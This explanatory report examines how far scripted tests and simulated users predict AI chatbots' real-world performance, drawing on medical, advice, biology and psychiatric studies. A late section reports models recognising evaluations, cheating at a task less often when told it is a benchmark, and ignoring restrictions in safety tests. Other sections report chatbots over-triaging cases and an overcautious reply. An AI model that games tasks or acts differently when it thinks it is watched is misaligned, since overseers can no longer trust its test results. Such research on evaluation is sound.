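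Developers usually learn more from a failure with a simulated user than from a success. If a clinician agrees that a patient might well send the same messages, one bad conversation proves that the chatbot can fail. A high success rate may only mean that the simulated users were easy to help. Someone still has to read the failed conversations, because the simulator may be at fault. Some simulators in Zhou and colleagues' test began by introducing themselves as the customer service agent. The four models trained specifically to imitate people or users led to lower success rates than real customers did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

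Simulation also allows comparisons that would be very hard to make with people. Researchers can simulate a calm patient and a frightened one with the same illness and no other differences, as PersonaChatBench and Matos and colleagues do. They can also rerun the whole test overnight after every change to a chatbot.

Defenders of simulation seldom claim that it can replace people. Despite their results, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. They also suggest using several simulators, since a result that appears with all of them is less likely to be a quirk of one. Huang cites evidence more favourable to simulation from PRISM-X, an experiment on personalised models led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also worked on the Oxford trial. The experiment found similar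 effects in participants and in their simulated twins.

A developer who can't afford a trial will usually use scripted scenarios instead, so simulated users are worthwhile if they predict real users' results better than scripts do. In the Oxford trial, they did so for identifying conditions. The simulated patients' score was at least 26 points higher than real people's, but the models' score when given the script directly was much further off. For dispositions, the simulated conversations came no closer to people's results than giving the models the script did.

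Developers also want to use simulators to predict which of two models will work better with users. The τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators can do this, because each gave people only one agent, GPT-5.2 in one study and GPT-4o in the other. A simulator that overstates every agent's score by ten points would still rank the agents correctly, but one that overstates the scores of chatty agents more than those of terse ones could rank them incorrectly. Researchers would have to give people at least two agents on the same tasks to check the simulator's ranking.

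## Studies of people asking about their own problems

Participants in the Oxford and Berlin trials asked about someone else's symptoms. Studies of people asking about their own problems avoid that artificiality, but researchers have to work out the right answer afterwards and keep participants safe while testing the advice.

### How role-play could bias the results

Role-play can make people look worse at using chatbots than they are, because role-players can only guess when a chatbot asks about something the written case leaves out. A real patient may know the answer or be able to check, for instance by taking their temperature or pressing on the sore spot. As chatbots ask more follow-up questions, role-play trials could further underestimate how well real patients do with them.

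People also use pain and fear to judge how serious their own symptoms are. Someone with the worst headache of their life may go to hospital whatever the chatbot writes, whereas a participant who has only read about the headache must decide from the text alone.

Other effects make role-playing participants look better than real patients. Participants read in the written case that the headache came on suddenly, but a man who gets one at the cinema may not think the timing is worth mentioning. He may already be convinced that he is just tired, or he may not want to admit how much he drank. Participants can also choose an ambulance on a form without dealing with the consequences, whereas a parent at home at midnight has to think about who will look after the children.

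Nobody knows which effects are larger, and the balance may differ between tasks. Role-play could make people worse at naming conditions because they can't answer the chatbot's questions. It could also make them better at choosing urgent care because the choice has no consequences for them. The gap for real patients could therefore be larger or smaller than the 13-point interaction gap for dispositions in the Oxford trial.

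### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot designed to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent care appointments, and clinic staff had judged that none of them needed emergency care.

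Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The researchers sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen, with instructions to step in if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, was distressed by the conversation, or asked to stop, or if the advice could cause harm. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those went to their appointment.

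Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE appeared in The Lancet in October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). The physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. This is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations warranted a stop, a run of 100 without one would still happen about one time in 20. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians added or corrected something in three conversations, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six. In one of the three that Brodeur and colleagues describe, the physician asked more questions to rule out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the physician corrected the date of an operation. Someone using AMIE at home would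 have had no physician to ask those questions or give that advice.

Three doctors determined the final diagnosis by reading each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment, without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for about 75% of patients and came first for 56%.

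These figures may be too high, because AMIE could have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. The patients' own doctors received its list before the appointment and then wrote their conclusions in the records. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE suggested a sinus infection and the doctor agreed, the record would make AMIE look correct even if both were wrong. In 57% of the 44 questionnaires from doctors who had looked at AMIE's material, the doctor answered that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for the patients without a confirming test, as would be expected if it had influenced their doctors. But the difference could be due to chance, and those cases may have been easier.

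The study also can't show whether patients make better decisions with AMIE, because everyone already had an appointment and nobody had to use the conversation to decide whether to see a doctor or go to hospital. It measured how well AMIE diagnoses people who describe their own symptoms, but did not measure a user-assisted score or uplift. It also can't measure under-triage, because the researchers excluded emergencies. They also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or had only a phone to type on, and the participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

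Two patients had to drop out because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking. One wanted to talk about pregnancy and the other about mental health. Real patients sometimes come for a reason they haven't told anyone yet, and someone writing a case would have to add such a reason deliberately.

### The same system with actors and with patients

AMIE is one of very few systems that researchers have tested with both invented and real patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), 20 trained actors played 149 invented patients in text chats with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, so they probably described symptoms more clearly than most patients would. A later study, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), also had actors send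 images such as skin photographs and heart tracings.

| | Patient actors | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | Fixed in advance by the scenario | Worked out from records eight weeks later |
| What the doctors had to work with | Text chat only | An appointment, medical records and AMIE's transcript |
| Quality of diagnoses | AMIE better than the doctors | No significant difference |
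| Quality of treatment plans | AMIE better than the doctors | Similar safety; doctors' plans cheaper and more practical |
| Physicians' ratings of AMIE's conversations | Good | Better than with actors |
| Patients' ratings of AMIE's conversations | Higher | Lower, especially for trust |

AMIE did not outperform the clinic's doctors, although the results with actors suggested it would. Much of the difference between the two studies could come from the doctors, who had to type their questions in the earlier study, which is not how they normally work. In the clinic, they could examine the patient and had also read AMIE's interview. The researchers also cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length so that the judges couldn't tell which was AMIE's, and most of the suggestions they removed were AMIE's.

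The AI model had changed too. The clinic version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. The two sets of results therefore can't show how much accuracy AMIE lost by talking to real patients. To measure that, researchers could write up each clinic patient's case in full and have an actor present it to the same version of AMIE.

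Real patients rated AMIE lower than actors had, even though the model was newer. Fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private information at stake, so it makes sense that they would worry less about confidentiality. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of testing with actors.

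Physicians who read the clinic transcripts, by contrast, rated the conversations more highly than physicians had in the earlier study. They also gave higher ratings than the patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including whether AMIE showed empathy and understood the patient's concerns. A developer who relied on physicians to grade transcripts would have overestimated how satisfied the patients were.

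Google still tests new abilities on invented patients first. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, August 2026) introduced a version that talks to patients by video, again tested in simulated consultations.

### SymptomAI and the way a chatbot interviews people

The AMIE study tested one style of interview on 98 people. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, compared five styles on 13,917 people in the United States who used the Fitbit health app. The participants described their own symptoms to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026, and received no payment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version:

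- The first let the user lead the conversation, much as in an ordinary chat with Gemini.
- The second asked a fixed list of standard medical questions, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse.
- The third covered the same topics but could adapt its questions.
- The fourth chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after every message.
- The fifth also chose its own questions but gave the list only at the end.

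To find out the right diagnosis, the researchers asked participants, straight after the conversation or two weeks later, what a health professional had told them. They obtained usable diagnoses from 1,228 people, about 9% of those who completed a conversation. For 517 of these people, two family doctors each read the transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions hidden, and listed five possible diagnoses. A third doctor then compared their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written each one.

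All four versions that questioned the user were more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by about 28% on average. Questioning users therefore improved accuracy as well as the user ratings that Sayres and colleagues measured. The two versions that asked the standard questions medical students learn included the reported diagnosis among their top five suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot may therefore not need to be especially good at choosing questions.

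The researchers removed some of the conversations that would have been hardest for the chatbot. They left out people who typed fewer than ten words in total, then used Gemini to filter out conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. The filter probably removed more people from the user-led version, since the other versions pressed users for details. If so, the results understate how much questioning users helps.

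Dropouts could have the opposite effect, because a long series of questions may drive away impatient users, who would then not count in the accuracy figures. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. Comparing everyone assigned to each version, including those who gave up, would show whether the interviews still do better.

The diagnoses people reported are also uncertain. Their doctors may have been wrong, or people may have misremembered what their doctors said. Some had already received a diagnosis before they used SymptomAI, which could make their cases easier to diagnose. For example, someone who knows they have gout is more likely to mention that the pain is in their big toe.

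SymptomAI's odds of listing the reported diagnosis were about 2.6 times those of the doctors who read its transcripts. Its advantage was largest when the doctors weren't confident in their own lists. The third doctor ranked SymptomAI's list best in more than half of the cases, compared with the one third expected by chance. But the doctors couldn't ask their own questions, examine anyone or look anything up, so although SymptomAI interpreted these transcripts well, it might not outperform a doctor who had met the patient.

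Breda and colleagues also tested SymptomAI on 1,509 people recruited through a survey company, in case Fitbit users were unusual. Its top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users. However, the survey participants had filled in a detailed questionnaire, which the researchers rearranged to look like a chat. The test suggests that SymptomAI can diagnose a wider group of people, but it provides little evidence of how they would have described their symptoms in a conversation.

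Like the AMIE study, the SymptomAI study assessed only the chatbot's list of diagnoses. Users never had to pick one, so the Oxford figure most comparable to SymptomAI's 72% and 78% is the 65.7% of conversations in which GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition. However, the two studies covered different illnesses and marked answers differently.

### Health questions from a university competition

Unlike AMIE and SymptomAI, the four models tested in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) were general chatbots of the kind most people use. In a week-long competition at a US university in autumn 2024, 34 students and staff submitted 212 health questions with the models' replies, and one of nine physicians rated each reply.

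The physicians gave 76% of the replies at least 3 out of 5 for validity. The researchers counted these replies as accurate, although a 3 meant only "average". The physicians gave 67% of the replies a low score for harm. About two thirds of the replies came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o had the highest share counted as accurate, at 85% (22 of 26), but with so few replies its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

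The competition is weak evidence about how often chatbots mislead people who ask about their own health. Participants could ask about imagined symptoms or pose as doctors. The prizes included $1,000 for the highest-rated entry and another $1,000 for the participant whose entries received the highest ratings for harm, which gave participants a reason to seek out unusually good and unusually bad replies. Only one physician rated each reply, so there was no check on whether another would have agreed.

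The physicians could judge how well a reply answered the question, but they couldn't tell whether the question adequately described the person's condition. If a vomiting patient doesn't mention having diabetes, advice on food poisoning may look reasonable to a physician who sees only the question. Even a large collection of genuine questions would have this problem unless researchers also learned what the patients had left out. AMIE's researchers could learn this from medical records, and SymptomAI's could learn part of it by asking for the diagnosis.

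### Advice on careers, relationships and other personal problems

Outside medicine, the right answer is often even harder to establish. The most useful trial is by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants reported following GPT-4o's advice on their own problems, but the advice had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies.

The detailed results make a hidden benefit less likely. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice about their problems reported greater improvements in well-being than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who act on advice may simply be more motivated to change something, or more willing to report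 that a change helped. About 6 to 8% of participants in every group crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, so the averages don't seem to hide a subgroup that the advice harmed.

Giving GPT-4o information about the participant had a small effect. The share of participants who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher than with impersonal advice, but not higher than after a chat about hobbies. A scripted scenario usually provides all the relevant background, so it may be closer to a conversation with a chatbot that already has information about its user than to a first conversation.

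In the trial, a second model checked every message and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful, so the results don't show that GPT-4o gives safe advice by itself. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. People talked to GPT-4o only once, mostly about fairly minor problems, and the trial relied on their own reports of whether they had followed the advice. The control group also received some advice, so the trial can't show what would have happened to people who got none or who talked to a friend.

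To prepare the filter, the researchers asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate how harmful sample replies were. Agreement between them ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This disagreement shows why scripted scenarios would be difficult to write for personal advice. The researchers excluded the least consistent raters and the replies that divided the others most. An evaluation based only on the remaining replies would leave out many of the problems for which people most need advice.

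Researchers can avoid this difficulty by asking experts which of two answers they prefer. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI models' advice on well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o, the model in the UK trial, beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

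Experts thought that AI gave more effective advice than people did, while in the UK trial GPT-4o's advice had no measurable lasting benefit over a casual chat. These results are compatible, because the UK trial had no group that received advice from Reddit. AI advice could be better than human advice even if neither does much for well-being after three weeks. But the trial doesn't support a developer who takes the experts' word "effective" to mean that the advice would improve people's lives.

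People's feelings straight after a conversation are also an unreliable guide to lasting benefit. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised people's mood more than writing a journal did, but didn't test whether the improvement lasted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people over repeated conversations. An AI that tried to build a relationship with them made them feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than one that avoided doing so. This benefit shrank over time, and their psychological and social health did not improve.

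Purpose-built systems may do better, since general chatbots aren't designed to improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, describes a six-week randomised trial of an app for US college students that combines a chatbot with short, research-based exercises. Any benefit could come from the exercises as well as the conversation, so it wouldn't show that asking ChatGPT about a difficult flatmate helps.

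Trials in which people ask about their own legal or financial problems are much harder to find. Luettgau and colleagues cite studies of legal advice from AI models, but grading the advice doesn't show what a tenant facing eviction would do with it. Financial advice should be easier to test, because some choices have a right answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion. If two funds hold the same shares, the one with lower fees is better. An investment of £10,000 that grows by 5% a year is worth about £43,200 after 30 years, but about £37,500 if higher fees reduce the growth to 4.5%. Researchers could let people ask a chatbot about their own savings and then check which fund they bought.

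## What the gap means for safety tests of AI models

Developers and governments also use scripted tests to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, mishandle a mental health crisis or break its operator's rules while working unsupervised. A misleading score can do more damage in these tests than in a comparison of symptom checkers, because a company may rely on the score when deciding to release a model.

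The medical studies suggest a general argument against relying on such tests:

1. Developers base the claim that a model is safe on its replies to scripted prompts.
2. People's own conversations differ from the scripts in wording, in length and in what the model knows about the person.
3. These differences change what the model does, sometimes enough to turn a safe reply into a harmful one.
4. Good behaviour on the scripts therefore does not establish that the model is safe in use.

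Developers combine scripted tests with other checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But the public can't use a model before its release, so developers have to rely more on tests until then.

There is good evidence that these differences can affect a model's advice. Typing errors changed some treatment recommendations in the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, and relatives' reassuring remarks made ChatGPT Health's advice less urgent in borderline cases. Other differences have much less effect, such as the positive or negative framing that Yun and colleagues tested.

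The conclusion is also modest, since a model that passes may well be safe. Taken alone, the argument would count against any test. A crash test differs from every real crash, but it is still informative if it is at least as severe as most of them.

### Whether harsh scripts can put a limit on the risk

The best defense of scripted tests is that testers could write scripts more difficult than anything users are likely to do. By this argument, a model that handles those scripts should also handle ordinary use, just as a bridge that has held 100 tonnes should hold 10.

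Testing a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry works because a heavier load is harder on it in every way that matters. Stress-testing an AI model works fairly well for requests it should always refuse, such as how to make a weapon. If skilled testers with plenty of time can't get the instructions, a less skilled person probably won't either.

A model with millions of users faces far more attempts to misuse it than testers can make. If it refuses all 1,000 attempts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million similar attempts.

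The reply is much weaker for advice, because conversations can't be ranked on a single scale of harshness. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, the models were more careful when the opening message sounded alarming, and ChatGPT Health did better on textbook emergencies than on a less dramatic asthma attack. Making the cases more alarming would therefore have made them easier. Attacks by hostile testers also don't cover ordinary omissions, such as a tired parent forgetting to mention a symptom.

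A test made up only of emergencies has another weakness, which is that a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of a harsh script is a test in which experts switch off the model's safeguards and try to get the best possible performance from it. If the model still can't do the task, a novice is unlikely to get the answer from it. A novice might still succeed by supplying what the model lacks, as people did in the experiment with bird photographs, but novices have less to add than experienced birdwatchers do, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, because the novice still has to get the knowledge out of the model and use it.

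### A trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such models helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

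Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless and is common in research. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

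The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The control group could use search engines and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search answers. The trial therefore measures how much AI models help compared with web search without AI answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

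| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks, actual | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Biologists, other subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record expected the models to more than double the completion rate. But hardly anyone in the AI group or the comparison group finished, and the AI group did no better.

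With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if they had tripled the odds, it would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was close to statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The second comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to keep attending. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

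After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have somewhat reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect on a typical task is unlikely.

Part of the shortfall came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials when participants were assembling DNA. The written tests had therefore overestimated the models as well as what beginners could do with them. How participants used the models may also have mattered. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model spot a problem. But people who used the models more did not grow cells more successfully, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful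 than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading about it.

The trial can't measure an interaction gap, because a language model can't do the laboratory work alone and so has no score of its own on the same tasks. It does show that a high score on written questions is a poor guide to how many more novices will succeed with a model's help.

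Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them and could not study the tasks at home. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or carry out the whole procedure.

An average can also hide effects on the people who matter most for security. Five beginners completed the core tasks without AI. A model that greatly helped one beginner in a hundred would hardly change the average in a trial of this size. The researchers looked for groups that benefited more and found none, but only the cell-growing task had enough successes for them to check.

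### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

High scores can also make a model's advice look safer than it is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies in March and April 2026. It used 112 invented cases covering problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. Each kind of problem appeared at four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

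GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the person affected or from someone close to them. The message had to include every fact needed to judge the urgency. The chatbots chose one of the four levels and explained their choice.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the researchers gave related versions of the same cases to every chatbot. Among cases that at least 75% of a separate panel of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the rate was 8.1%. Both rates are far below the 52% in the original test of ChatGPT Health, but the two tests used different cases and products.

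In all 23 misses, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It often recognised that the person was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but did not recommend immediate care because there was no suicidal intent or violence. All 23 answers and nearly all the correct ones came with a high confidence rating, so the ratings would not have helped anyone find the mistakes.

Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case called for. Only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week received the right answer, which is worse than guessing. The clinicians disagreed more about the two middle levels of urgency, so some of these errors may reflect cases with no clear answer.

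Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. A developer who reported only missed emergencies would therefore reward caution without showing the exaggeration that came with it. People who often receive needless warnings may stop taking them seriously, although this test couldn't measure that.

The format made little difference this time. The chatbots handled 96.2% of emergencies correctly when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels, compared with about 94% before. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones from the same family. Two of the researchers are employees of Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, and a third is a contractor there. The researchers have published enough detail for others to repeat the test.

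### What one complete message leaves out

The typical message in the psychiatric test was 564 words long. Few people in a crisis would write so much, or include every fact a psychiatrist would want. Even participants in the Oxford trial, who had a written case in front of them, often left facts out of their first message.

Some psychiatric patients don't know that they are ill. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that a person with mania may want to discuss a grand plan, and a person with paranoia the people they believe are after them. Someone who hasn't slept for four nights might ask for help with a loan application for a new business. The sleeplessness and the sudden plan are the signs of danger, but the request is about money, and a chatbot might just help with the form. The test included messages from relatives to cover some people who wouldn't seek help themselves, but a relative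 who writes to a chatbot has already noticed that something is wrong.

Conversation length creates a separate problem. If a chatbot responds badly to 1% of messages, it scores 99% on a test of single messages. But if the errors are independent, a person who sends it 50 messages has about a 39% chance of getting at least one bad reply, since the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the errors cluster in a few conversations, fewer people will get a bad reply, but those who do will get several.

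Risk can also build up when no single reply is bad. A chatbot might agree each evening that a lonely user is better off without a particular friend. Each reply could look sympathetic and reasonable to a grader, even though together they help to cut the person off. Scripts with several messages can catch some of this. Using simulated users, Mittal and colleagues found chatbots that withdrew a correct warning once the user made light of it. But a ten-turn script can't show what happens over three months.

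### Advice that is safe for one person and harmful to another

Whether advice is harmful often depends on who receives it. Suggestions for eating 500 fewer calories a day are ordinary for most adults who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A safety grader who sees only the question and the reply, like the physicians in the university competition, can't tell these two users apart and would probably pass the advice in both cases. Adding graders doesn't help unless they know about the user.

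The psychiatric test avoided the problem by putting all the relevant circumstances into the message. This gave the graders a firm basis for their marks, but it also gave the chatbots information that many users would leave out. A short message with no background is closer to real use but may have no right answer. Researchers could grade the same replies twice, with and without the user's history, to measure how much harm the usual method misses.

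Results from OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, suggest how much the information in a prompt can matter. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test. The rate was 25% when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, and zero when it also included measurements such as laboratory results. These percentages come from the same four emergency cases, and a person at home would seldom have laboratory results to add.

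### Models that recognise a test

A scripted test could reproduce a real conversation word for word and still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

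A model's reasoning can raise the possibility of a test without changing what the model does, so this figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. Some small experiments have measured the effect on behaviour directly. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

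This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, the model would look much more honest in tests it recognises than it really is. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model on peralice's wider set of tasks, but it exploited a flaw in a programming benchmark that was not designed as a trap.

OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real work when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

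Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the researchers gave the correct purpose and in the other when they gave a wrong one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real work. For example, an agent might ignore a restriction because it thinks the test is about persistence. Some of the gap could also come from differences between the test situations and the real ones, which were comparable but not identical.

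Knowing how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to correct its score. Anthropic reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its results suggest.

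These experiments mostly concern agents that carry out tasks, and they don't show that chatbots give more careful medical advice when they recognise a test. A case that ends with an instruction to choose A, B, C or D is easy to recognise as a test. Recognition also weakens the argument for harsh scripts, because extreme and unusual scripts look less like anything a real user would send.

### Adding people to safety tests

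Some researchers want safety tests to include users' interactions with the model. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that current methods systematically miss harms that emerge as people keep using a system. It proposes principles for designing tests that can detect these harms and describes the practical obstacles to running such tests on a large scale. It also notes that the makers of medicines and cars study their products' effects on people during development and after release.

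The US standards institute NIST has a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) that tests each application in three ways, according to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what the application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it normally, and researchers look at the good and bad effects.

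*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around the user's dietary needs, and a third planned trips.

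NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The table shows the scores based on the judgements of annotators who read the conversations. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

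NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task. For each application, though, the scripted prompts gave a misleading picture of ordinary use. They made the trip planner look 2.3 points safer than it was with people, the television guide 1.3 points safer, and the meal planner 2.7 points riskier.

The prompts may explain this. The trip planner received five routine questions, such as how to get from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport. The meal planner received eight prompts, nearly all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and several contained a trap, such as a nut allergy or a request for meat as raw as possible. Such complications probably come up less often when people plan their own meals.

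Red teaming came much closer, with scores slightly higher than those for ordinary use in all three rows. But on one of the annotators' measures of how useful the replies were, the television guide and the meal planner did worse with ordinary users than with the red team. The meal planner scored 5.12 with ordinary users and 3.35 with the red team, where a higher score is worse. Red teams may miss such problems because they are trying to make an application break its rules.

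Users and annotators also noticed different things. Field testers gave the television guide the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but only mid-scale scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Annotators gave it a worse score on following its rules. Those rules also forbade withholding permitted information, so an overcautious reply counted as a violation.

The pilot demonstrates the method more than it measures risk. The television guide's score for model testing rests on only three prompts, and the published examples include no margins of error. Even people who read the whole conversation often found it hard to judge. In 111 of 741 judgments (15%) from an early round, annotators answered that they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

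NIST plans larger field tests in which several thousand people would use applications over multiple sessions, some of them under control conditions. A control group would let researchers measure uplift. They could not do so in the pilot's field test because its instructions had everyone use an application. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations themselves.

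## How to check whether a scenario score predicts results with people

Evaluators can check whether a scenario test predicts results with people by comparing models' scores on a set of cases with the scores of people who used those models on the same cases. A university can similarly check its entrance exam by comparing applicants' exam scores with the grades they later earn.

### Measuring predictive validity

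The evaluator first chooses the outcome the test should predict. For health advice, this would usually be whether people choose the right level of care. The evaluator then gives the same cases to models alone and to people using them, and marks both sets of answers by the same rules. Those rules can count missed emergencies for more than unnecessary appointments.

The next step is to fit a relation between the two scores on some of the cases. The simplest is a straight line:

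predicted user-assisted score = a + b × model-alone score

Suppose a is 25 and the slope b is 0.3. For a new case that the model gets right 80% of the time, the line predicts that 49% of users will get it right. If 40% do, the prediction is off by 9 points.

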